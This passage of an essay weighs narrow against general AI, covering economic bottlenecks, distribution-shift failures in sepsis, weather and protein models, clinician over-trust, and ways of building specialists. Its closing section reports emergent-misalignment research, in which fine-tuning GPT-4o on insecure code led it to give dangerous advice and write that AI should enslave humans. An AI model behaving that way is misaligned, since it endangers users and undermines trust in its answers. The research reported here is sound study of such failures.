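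Javorsky is probably right that more intelligence alone would not cure cancer soon, and the tools she recommends are worth building whatever happens with AGI. But she has not shown that general AI would add little. Today's obstacles might slow a million virtual biologists much less than they slow human scientists, and nobody has yet been able to test that.

### When only one step gets faster

Suppose that a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 3 years for discovery and 9 for testing and approval. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take 9 years, so development would be only a third faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

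speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the improved step's share of the total time, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. With p at 0.25, making discovery ten times faster speeds up the whole process 1.29 times, and instant discovery would speed it up 1.33 times. A superintelligence would therefore be barely more useful than a good narrow tool unless it also sped up the other nine years.

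Improving drug candidates can matter more than speeding up their development. About 8 percent of the drugs that entered trials in the 2010s, or one in about 12, were approved. If twice as many passed, a company would need only about 6 candidates for each approval. No single drug would reach patients sooner, but the company could produce about twice as many drugs with the same budget and the same number of trial patients.

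Most of that improvement would have to come from choosing better proteins for drugs to target, where AI has yet to show an advantage. Narrow methods can help with this choice, even though it seems to call for a broad understanding of disease. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if genetic studies in people had already linked their target to the disease. Researchers can look for such links with ordinary statistics, provided someone has collected the genetic and medical records.

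### Weak links and the whole economy

Economists make a similar calculation for whole economies. Charles Jones of Stanford calls a task a **weak link** if it limits what everything else can produce. For example, a restaurant with an excellent chef can't serve many meals if it has no waiters.

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can substitute more of one thing for less of another. If it is one-half, the formula for total output is the same as Amdahl's law, with p as the improved tasks' share of all costs. Suppose AI makes a fifth of the economy ten times as productive. Output then rises by 22 percent, and it could never rise by more than 25 percent, however productive AI made that fifth. If the elasticity is 1, so that substitution is easier, output rises by 58 percent, and further improvements could raise it without limit.

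Farming is an example of this. American farmers became many times more productive during the 20th century, but people didn't eat many times more food. Farming shrank to a tiny part of the economy, and growth came to depend on everything else. Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model of future automation in which weak links have a similar effect. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

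The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could do or assist with about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He estimated from early experiments that AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 14 percent. Multiplying the share of tasks by the cost saving gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested fairly easy tasks.

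Later estimates are mostly higher:

- Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put different numbers into Acemoglu's method and got a median of 0.68 percentage points *a year*, or about 7 percent over a decade.
- The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) estimated that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035.
- Anthropic (2025) estimated from conversations with its own model that AI could add 1.8 points a year to the growth of US labour productivity. It later cut this to about 1 point to allow for tasks that the model fails.

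The assumptions matter more than the method, since the same method can give answers ten times apart. None of these estimates separates narrow AI from general-purpose models, and most are largely about language models. If narrow systems cover fewer tasks, calculations of this kind will produce smaller estimates for them. But Acemoglu also argued that larger gains were possible if the industry stopped concentrating on human-like conversation and gave nurses, teachers and electricians reliable information for their particular work.

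These figures also leave out much of what people want from medicine. Output statistics count what people spend on a treatment, so a cheap cure that replaced years of expensive care could reduce measured output. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in 2006 that a permanent 1 percent fall in cancer deaths would be worth almost $500 billion to current and future Americans, based on what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. Growth statistics would not include most of that value. A narrow system could therefore be one of the most valuable inventions of the century without changing the economy's growth rate.

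### The argument for breadth

Amdahl's law can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI makes half of the economy's tasks free and weak links are as strong as in the example above, output can at most double. At 90 percent of tasks, output can rise tenfold, and at 99 percent, a hundredfold. Most of the potential gain comes from the last few tasks, which a collection of specialized systems would be most likely to miss.

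In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree with Amodei and other company leaders who expect most of AI's benefits to come through science. They cite official statistics in which private research and development accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of yearly US productivity growth. Much more growth comes from investment and from improvements that ordinary businesses make as they work. They also point out that researchers do many different kinds of work, so by the time an AI could replace them entirely, it could probably replace most other people who work at a computer.

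Erdil and Barnett have a stake in this too, since they later founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Growth accounting of this kind can also miss benefits that spread from one firm's research to others, and it places almost no value on longer lives. Still, the argument is convincing about measured output. If AI could do nearly any job, an economy could grow by adding more AI workers, whereas one that had excellent drug-design software would still have to wait for more people to do everything else.

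Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compare Deep Blue with ChatGPT. Deep Blue's chess victory changed hardly anyone's economic forecasts. ChatGPT was mediocre at most things when it came out in 2022, but it changed what investors and governments expected from AI because people could use it for so many kinds of work. Yudkowsky and Soares think advanced AI is extremely dangerous, so they are not making this comparison to promote it.

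However, Deep Blue is a poor test of narrow AI's benefits, because very few people need a machine to play chess for them. It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT with the narrow systems that detect credit card fraud, plan delivery routes or forecast the weather, which have been valuable for years without attracting much attention. Changing people's expectations also isn't the same as benefiting them. The comparison with Deep Blue does show one advantage of generality, which is that users can find new uses for a general system without asking an engineer to build anything.

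### Whether many narrow systems add up

Amdahl's law applies in the same way whether one AI speeds up every step or several narrow tools each speed up one. Suppose the 12 years of drug development consist of 3 years of discovery, 3 of recruitment and paperwork, and 6 of treating patients and waiting for results. A narrow tool that made discovery ten times faster would cut the total to 9.3 years, and a second that did the same for recruitment and paperwork would cut it to 6.6. A general AI that did both jobs equally well would give the same total, unless it also shortened the 6 years of treatment and waiting.

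Cost would not necessarily rule out a similar approach to the whole economy. The US government's database of occupations lists about 19,000 tasks. If a narrow AI for each task cost $10 million, the total would be $190 billion. Javorsky quotes a projection that private investors will spend $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026 alone.

The harder problem is that these 19,000 descriptions don't each define a clear problem with data to learn from. "Resolve customer complaints" means different things in a bank and a hospital, and many tasks require physical work. Jobs also include a lot of unlisted work, such as noticing that two departments have misunderstood each other, which narrow tools leave to people. If that work is 10 percent of the total and the tools do everything else at no cost, output can rise at most tenfold under the same assumption of strong weak links. That would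 still be an enormous gain, and people would still have important work to do.

Somebody also has to choose the tools and pass results from one to the next. People do this in planetary defence, where there are few decisions. With thousands of tools and millions of decisions, people would become the weak link, and companies would be tempted to give the job to a general-purpose model. Aguirre accepts something like this when he proposes composite systems that are highly general and capable as a whole, although each part is far from AGI, with people able to monitor how the parts work together. Such a system might well be easier to control than a single AGI, but it would get its breadth by being general, so it is not evidence that narrow AI is enough.

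Narrow systems could probably provide many of the specific benefits people expect from AI, especially where good data exist and the answer is easy to check. They are much less likely to provide the very fast economic growth that some people expect from AGI, because such growth depends on automating nearly everything, including the work of connecting the tools.

### The price of waiting

Aguirre admits that cures would take longer without AGI and considers this a real drawback. He thinks we should accept the delay, because people could still build AGI later, once it was safe, and almost everyone would still get the rewards. This is too optimistic about people who are already ill. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and those who die during the delay would get none of those rewards.

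A rough calculation shows how many people might die if AGI is delayed. Suppose that with AGI, cures that prevent half of all cancer deaths would arrive five years sooner. Delay would then lead to about 25 million more deaths, equal to 0.3 percent of the world's population. If building AGI early raised the chance of human extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points, it would cause more deaths on average than it prevented, even without counting future generations. If AGI also prevented half of all other deaths, the threshold would be nearly 2 percentage points. Many people who worry about AGI think the extra risk is far above both thresholds, while many of those building it think the cures would come much more than five years sooner.

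## Where narrow systems become unreliable

Narrow systems can only provide these benefits if they work on the cases people give them, which always differ a little from their training data. Engineers call this difference **distribution shift**. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, the climate warms, or a company starts selling its program in a country with older patients. Small shifts often do little harm, but after a large one a narrow system can be badly wrong without warning.

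Suppose an engineer trains a simple program to judge from a mole's width whether it is cancerous, using only moles between 2 and 10 mm wide. Such programs often turn a score z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If training settles on z = width − 6, the formula gives an 8 mm mole an 88 percent chance of being cancerous. It gives a 30 mm birthmark less than a one in 20 billion chance of being harmless, although the training data contained nothing that wide and many large birthmarks are harmless. Large neural networks are more complicated, but ordinary training only rewards good answers on the training cases and doesn't make a network less confident on cases unlike any of them.

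The computer scientist Alan Bundy wrote in *Communications of the ACM* in 2017 that AI systems need "an internal model of their scope and limitations", so that they can recognise an unsuitable case and warn the user. Without one, a medical program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it can't diagnose. Bundy also blamed users, who see a machine beat everyone at Go and assume it must be clever in other ways.

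### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a program that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

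*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.63 for the sepsis prediction program across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The program raised alarms for 18 percent of the patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only about 12 percent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

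University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened. The program had therefore partly learned to predict what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores produced after a doctor had acted. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to patients.

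So the main mistake was the choice of what to predict, which would have caused trouble even without distribution shift. Results from other hospitals are better evidence of a shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the same program with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from differences in test methods.

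Epic released a second version in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own patients and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time roughly matching Epic's own figures, and it beat the old version at every site.

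To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Epic's program had to sound the alarm at a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could have had poor results. Even with the right settings, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients who set off an alarm had sepsis. The study did not measure whether the program saved lives. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

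### Storms stronger than any in the data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model called FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed all the training data from times when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Because stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres, this took out roughly all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 and above. The removed storms stood in for storms stronger than any on record, which researchers have no observations of to check forecasts against.

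Researchers trained FourCastNet without strong storms, which removed a quarter of the data. To rule out the smaller dataset as the cause of any failure, they also trained it with a random quarter removed and the strong storms left in. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The copies trained with strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The copies trained without them barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, whereas a Category 5 storm in this data is below 970. If a forecast began when the storm was already strong, they predicted it would weaken. Sun and colleagues describe one such forecast as "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either, because these copies did about as well as the others on everyday weather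 and weaker storms.

The researchers also deleted strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data. FourCastNet could still forecast strong storms in that ocean to some extent, apparently because it had learned from storms in the other one. Powerful storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures can be just as low, because different physical processes drive them. The training data need to include an event that works the same way.

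FourCastNet is an older model, and researchers disagree about newer ones. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies. It found that AI models are mostly better than physics-based ones at forecasting extreme temperatures and the paths of tropical storms, but that physics-based models are still better at forecasting record-breaking events, on which there is less evidence.

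Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, think that many of these comparisons are unfair. A single AI forecast tends to average out extremes, as with the storm that could hit either of two towns, but a single run of a physics-based model does not. They instead compared sets of many forecasts, using heat records from 2022. The record was hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based set in 39 to 45 percent of cases, compared with 9 to 21 percent for two AI models. A standard statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI models still had better overall scores.

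This is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any earlier one for that place, month and hour, so a record for London might be an ordinary temperature in Madrid. The storms deleted in the FourCastNet experiment had no equivalent anywhere in the tropics. Storm strength also remains a weakness. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 2026) found that the best AI model they tested predicted storm locations better than ECMWF for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate their strongest winds. Newer AI models can probably handle most local records, but nobody has shown that they can handle events with no precedent anywhere.

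### Proteins that should have changed shape

Protein predictors can also give wrong predictions high confidence scores. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, on 200 proteins, replacing more and more of their amino acids with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. Even with 40 percent replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall shape for single-chain proteins. With 20 percent replaced, its average confidence score was 0.62, and biologists commonly treat scores above 0.6 as confident.

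Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the experiment shows that the predictions hardly respond to damage, but not exactly how wrong they are. A smaller test is more convincing because it used 15 proteins that experiments had already shown to switch to another shape after particular changes. When Feldman and colleagues targeted the same parts of the chain, AlphaFold 3's predictions barely changed.

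In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four programs, including AlphaFold 3, that predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and replaced every amino acid in the binding site with glycine, the smallest one. This removed nearly everything that had held the ATP there, but all four programs still put it in the same place. When the researchers filled the site with bulky amino acids instead, some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

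These failures matter little to a biologist who looks up an ordinary natural protein, but much more to someone who designs new proteins or wants to know what a mutation does, because the programs may return the familiar shape even when it is no longer right.

### Why rare events are hard

An accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time if it looks for something rare. Suppose a disease affects 5 people in 1,000, about the rate at which ordinary screening found cancers in the MASAI trial. A test catches 90 percent of cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of healthy people (its specificity). Among 100,000 people, 500 have the disease and the test finds 450 of them. It also raises 4,975 false alarms among the 99,500 healthy people. The share of alarms that are real is

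450 / (450 + 4,975) ≈ 8 percent

For half of the alarms to be real, the test would have to clear about 99.5 percent of healthy people. If the disease affected one person in a million, only about one alarm in 55,000 would be real.

The test is still useful because it narrows the search from 100,000 people to about 5,400, and someone without an alarm has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of having the disease. Acting on an alarm is reasonable if the next step is a second scan, but a terrible idea if the next step can't be undone. Bundy recalls that a moonrise and a flock of geese set off missile early-warning systems, and that people stopped a response. He and many other computer scientists argued against the American "Star Wars" missile shield of the 1980s, which would have had to fire within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check.

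Passing many tests is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So after 300 tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In general, the limit after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

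The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. FourCastNet could have passed any number of tests on ordinary weather and still failed on a Category 5 storm. There are no real cases to test on when the event has never occurred, such as having to deflect an asteroid headed for a city. At the same confidence level, DART's one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent.

Engineers can use simulations instead, or hold back the worst known cases as Sun and colleagues did. But a simulation contains only the difficulties its makers thought of. A well-tested theory is a better reason for trust. Astronomers can rely on orbit calculations for an impact that has never happened because the same laws govern every asteroid they have tracked. Engineers have no such assurance about a program that has only learned patterns from past cases.

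### Too much trust, and too little

People could in principle catch a narrow system's errors, but they often follow its suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

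The AI in this experiment was fake, and a product that made so many mistakes would probably not stay on sale for long, so the figures may overstate the danger in a real clinic. But a more reliable AI could make people less watchful.

A more recent pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found that its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement and made little use of the AI.

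It can be reasonable for staff to ignore a system that is often wrong. If 12 percent of sepsis alarms are real, as in the first Michigan study, staff get about seven false alarms for every real one. A busy nurse soon learns that the next alarm is probably false.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is for the system to **abstain**, giving no answer on cases it can't handle. Epic recommends withholding its second sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available, because the scores are unreliable then. But between 10 and 30 percent of patients with sepsis, depending on the health system, already had it by then and never got a usable score. Abstaining helps these patients only if doctors are looking for sepsis anyway.

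Abstaining also requires a reliable sign that a case is unfamiliar. A simple range check would reject the 30 mm birthmark, but a check on pressure alone might not have caught FourCastNet's mistakes, because the training data still contained plenty of very low pressures from storms outside the tropics. AlphaFold 3's confidence score is meant to give such a sign, but in the mutation tests it fell too slowly.

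Another option is to build known physics into the model. Messori and colleagues found that systems combining machine learning with physics-based forecasts gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements on extreme weather. But this isn't guaranteed to work. In strong storms, wind and pressure should balance in a particular way. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this rule about as badly whether or not the training data included strong storms, so enforcing it might not have solved the problem. For sepsis, nobody has suitable equations to build in.

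Hospitals can also monitor a system by comparing its predictions with what happens and retraining it when they become less accurate. This works best for common events, because failures appear soon and often enough to count. Even then, the system's alarms can distort the comparison. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and the definition of sepsis in the 2026 study depends partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues warn that this could make the program look more accurate than it is. Monitoring also can't show how a system will handle an event that has not happened yet.

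A second, independent method can greatly reduce false alarms. If two tests like the one above make their mistakes independently, and doctors act only when both raise an alarm, the share of alarms that are real rises from 8 to 62 percent, but the share of cases missed also rises, from 10 to 19 percent.

Independent checks are hard to find, however. The four programs that left ATP in a ruined binding site made the same mistake, probably because they learned from much the same data, so checking one against another would not have caught it. A physics-based weather model is a better check on a learned one, which is a good reason for forecasting agencies to keep running both.

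Human review works only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree. If radiologists recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's, they would probably do less of the copying that Dratsch and colleagues found, but the extra step would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that having the AI explain its answer doesn't consistently help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

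### Whether broader knowledge helps

A system with broader knowledge should meet fewer cases that are completely new to it. Medical imaging provides some evidence for this. *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?* (2025) compared a general-purpose model with specialised ones at outlining structures in medical images. The specialists were better on familiar kinds of image and on fine detail. The general model was more reliable on difficult, unfamiliar images, and sometimes gave a usable answer where a specialist failed entirely.

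*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found something similar for models that handle both images and text. The medical models often won on the kinds of scan they had trained on, but did poorly on rare kinds. A little extra training on the task often shifted the results in the general models' favour. General models have improved a lot since 2025, so the medical models' lead on familiar kinds of scan may have shrunk.

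But broader training doesn't always produce the right kind of knowledge. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites a study in which many broad models for examining tissue samples picked up quirks of particular hospitals more strongly than the biology. In another study it cites, a smaller model was more robust than larger ones to changes in staining and scanning equipment.

Results in weather forecasting are also mixed. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on a wider range of data than most weather models use. In the studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, Aurora matched ECMWF's forecasts of a 2023 European heatwave for about a week. But it was the worst of five AI models at detecting atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that can cause floods.

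A general model therefore looks more useful as a second check on a specialist model than as its replacement. The study of medical outlining recommends using specialist models for routine cases and the general model to help with unusual ones. The general model might also catch problems like the herbal remedy that the dosing program had no field for.

General models also face unfamiliar cases, and their range makes them much harder to test. If people use a model for 1,000 kinds of task, showing that it fails less than 1 percent of the time on each would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, and nobody could list all the kinds of task in advance. The makers of the mole program can state that it covers moles from 2 to 10 mm wide, and a clinic can send everyone else to a doctor. The makers of a general model can't state its limits that clearly, so users often discover where it fails only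 by relying on it.

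## Whether a strong specialist can be built without a generalist

Specialists can only take the routine cases if engineers can build good ones, and in many fields the best system is now a general-purpose model. This is puzzling, because knowledge of Roman history has no obvious use in a coding assistant. AlphaFold and the learned weather models still lead in their fields, so Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) go too far in *On the creation of narrow AI* when they claim that the most competent system in *any* field is now a general one. Where general models do lead, somebody may have to build a risky general system first to get a good specialist, which is a problem for people who want narrow AI because it is safer.

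### Where general models lead

Software can check every line of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) split textbook solutions in calculus and related subjects into 26,116 small steps and compared general models with specialised provers on 280 of them. The weakest general model proved 65 percent of those steps, while the best of the three specialised provers proved 40 percent.

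This comparison is somewhat unfair to the provers. They have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while the general models are probably far larger. GPT-5.6, a general model, also translated the steps into Lean and may have put them in a form that suits similar models.

Specialised provers looked stronger a year earlier. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reported that one of them had solved 331 of 657 problems based on the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, up from a previous best of 86. But OpenAI announced the same summer that a "general-purpose reasoning LLM" had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) cites. Size may matter less than the 2026 comparison suggests. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), a fairly small language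 model, with 30 billion parameters, earned full marks on ten of twelve recent olympiad problems after training for this kind of mathematics.

In February 2025, OpenAI compared two of its systems on problems from the 2024 edition of an international programming contest. One of them, o1-ioi, had extra training in programming and handwritten strategies for the contest. It reached gold-medal level only with 10,000 attempts per problem instead of the usual 50. The newer general model o3 reached that level within 50 attempts, without the handwritten strategies. But o3 had other advantages besides breadth, and o1-ioi was itself adapted from a general model.

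The results in medicine conflict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues asked 149 American doctors to compare pairs of answers to medical questions without knowing which system had written them. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, to three leading general models. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost much more often than it won.

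However, the main set of 620 questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company ran the survey. On questions from OpenAI's HealthBench test, the lead in accuracy shrank to 14 points. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) also cites a 2025 study in which general models beat OpenEvidence and another clinical tool. In the paper's own tests, general models did much worse than task-specific ones, but the task was a very narrow one, matching medical terms to entries in a standard vocabulary.

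Researchers have also compared general models with versions that developers trained further on medical texts. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) found that the leading general models beat even the strongest medical one. *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical versions did worse than general models on real clinical text. The paper attributes this partly to the outdated models that developers started from, and partly to training data taken mostly from journal articles instead of patient records.

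*Medmarks* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. Medical versions of general models usually beat the models they were built from, so the extra training helps. But on one set of tests, a newer general model beat one of the medical versions, 0.559 to 0.552. The medical version still did better on open-ended questions. A specialist made this way may therefore have an advantage only until the next general model comes out.

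Other specialists have kept their lead for years. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list protein structures, chess and cancer detection in medical images as fields where narrow systems can outperform powerful general ones. In these fields every case has much the same form, and engineers can score each answer. Weather models also take in the same kinds of measurements every time, and engineers can check each forecast against the next day's weather. General models do best on tasks stated in ordinary language, where the answer may depend on almost anything, such as a patient's job, other drugs or recent holiday in Brazil when a doctor asks a question.

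A clear score isn't enough, though. Software can check Lean proofs perfectly, yet general models now seem to be ahead of specialists at writing them. The difference may be the supply of data. Meteorologists have recorded the atmosphere for decades, and a chess engine can play against itself millions of times. Mathematicians have written far fewer formal proofs, and most of the ideas a prover needs are in ordinary books and papers.

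### Skills that depend on simpler skills

Bengio and colleagues explain the success of general models by synergy, meaning that learning about many subjects lets a system reason by analogy between them. Michaud and colleagues tested a more specific explanation, that some skills are almost impossible to learn before simpler ones. A child who can't add, for example, would have trouble learning algebra from algebra problems alone.

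In this artificial task, the network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. It isn't given the positions, so it has to learn them from examples labeled with the right answer.

Take the string 1 0 1 1 0 1. Suppose skill A covers positions 1 and 4, which both contain a one. That makes two ones, so the answer is "even". Skill B covers positions 2 and 6, which contain a zero and a one, so the answer is "odd". The composite skill covers all four positions. They contain three ones, so the answer is "odd". A network that already has skills A and B doesn't need to look at the four positions again, because an even number plus an odd number is always odd. (Extra digits at the start of each string show which skill to use.)

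The real experiment had 64 positions. Each of the four simple skills covered four of them, and the composite skill covered all 16. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network also can't learn the composite skill one position at a time. If it has found 15 of the 16 positions, it still does no better than guessing, because the last digit changes the answer half the time.

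Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple skills and the composite one, with the composite skill making up a fifth of the examples. Twenty-seven of the networks learned the composite skill, typically within 200 million examples. The team trained another 40 networks on the composite skill alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

The successful networks probably computed the simple answers in an early layer and combined them in a later one. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite skill more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer until the network was as large as the two-layer ones did not help.

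The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and say it's unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a huge collection of text. The experiment also supports training on a narrower range of data than general models use. Its extra training data contained only the components of the composite skill, so it doesn't show that learning Roman history helps a model code. An engineer who knew every simpler skill that coding depends on could train a network on only those. But nobody has a complete list of those skills for coding or medicine, and training on nearly everything is one way to include the right ones without knowing what they are.

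### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If a network needs breadth only while it is learning, engineers could train a general model and then remove the skills they don't want. This is hard because skills usually share neurons. Ordinary training rewards right answers, whether or not the network keeps its skills separate. Many researchers also think that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several.

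Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated composite skills, then tried to keep only one by **pruning**, or deleting the parts of a network that matter least to the wanted skill. This removed the unwanted skill from some networks, but in others some of it survived even after they had deleted as much as they could without losing the wanted skill.

The results improved when they first trained the network further on the wanted skill, while minimising

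error + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²)

Here θ_i is one of the network's weights, each group g contains all the weights of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes it worthwhile to shrink a neuron the network hardly uses all the way to zero, which a plain sum of squares would not do. After training with this penalty and then pruning, the researchers could not recover any of the unwanted skill.

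They then compared three ways of making a small language model that specialises in Python, a programming language:

- They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and trained what was left on Python.
- They trained new models on Python from scratch.
- They used **distillation**, which trains a new model to copy the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next word or symbol.

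Pruning clearly beat the other two methods. For a given model size, it needed much less Python data to reach the same accuracy. It also did better in a test on handwritten digits, where the specialist only had to recognise even numbers. But the comparison does not count the enormous amount of text that Meta had already used to train Llama. Pruning is an efficient way to get a specialist from an existing general model, but someone still has to build the general model first.

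After some retraining, randomly deleting parts of Llama worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. If Llama had a separate set of Python neurons, random deletion should have destroyed many of them and done more damage. Either Llama has no such set or the researchers' fairly simple method could not find it.

The experiment also didn't test what else the pruned language models could do. A model with half its neurons missing might still write a convincing fraudulent email. The results are therefore good evidence that pruning saves computing power, but not that a pruned language model is narrow enough to be safe.

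### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Most companies that want a specialist use **fine-tuning** rather than pruning. Fine-tuning means training a general model further on examples from one field. The medical models and many of the specialised provers were built this way.

Fine-tuning a model for one task can damage its other skills. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) found that Kimina, a model fine-tuned to write Lean proofs, did markedly worse on ordinary mathematics problems than the model it came from. The paper therefore recommends using one model to work out the argument and another to write the formal proof. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour in medicine, where a general model would coordinate specialist ones and clinicians would make the final decisions.

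A more worrying side effect is **emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code and did not mention the flaws. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with practically none of the original model's.

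Fine-tuning did not have this effect when the code was secure, or when the user in each example requested the same flawed code for a computer security class. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced the effect by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice instead of code. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 41 percent.

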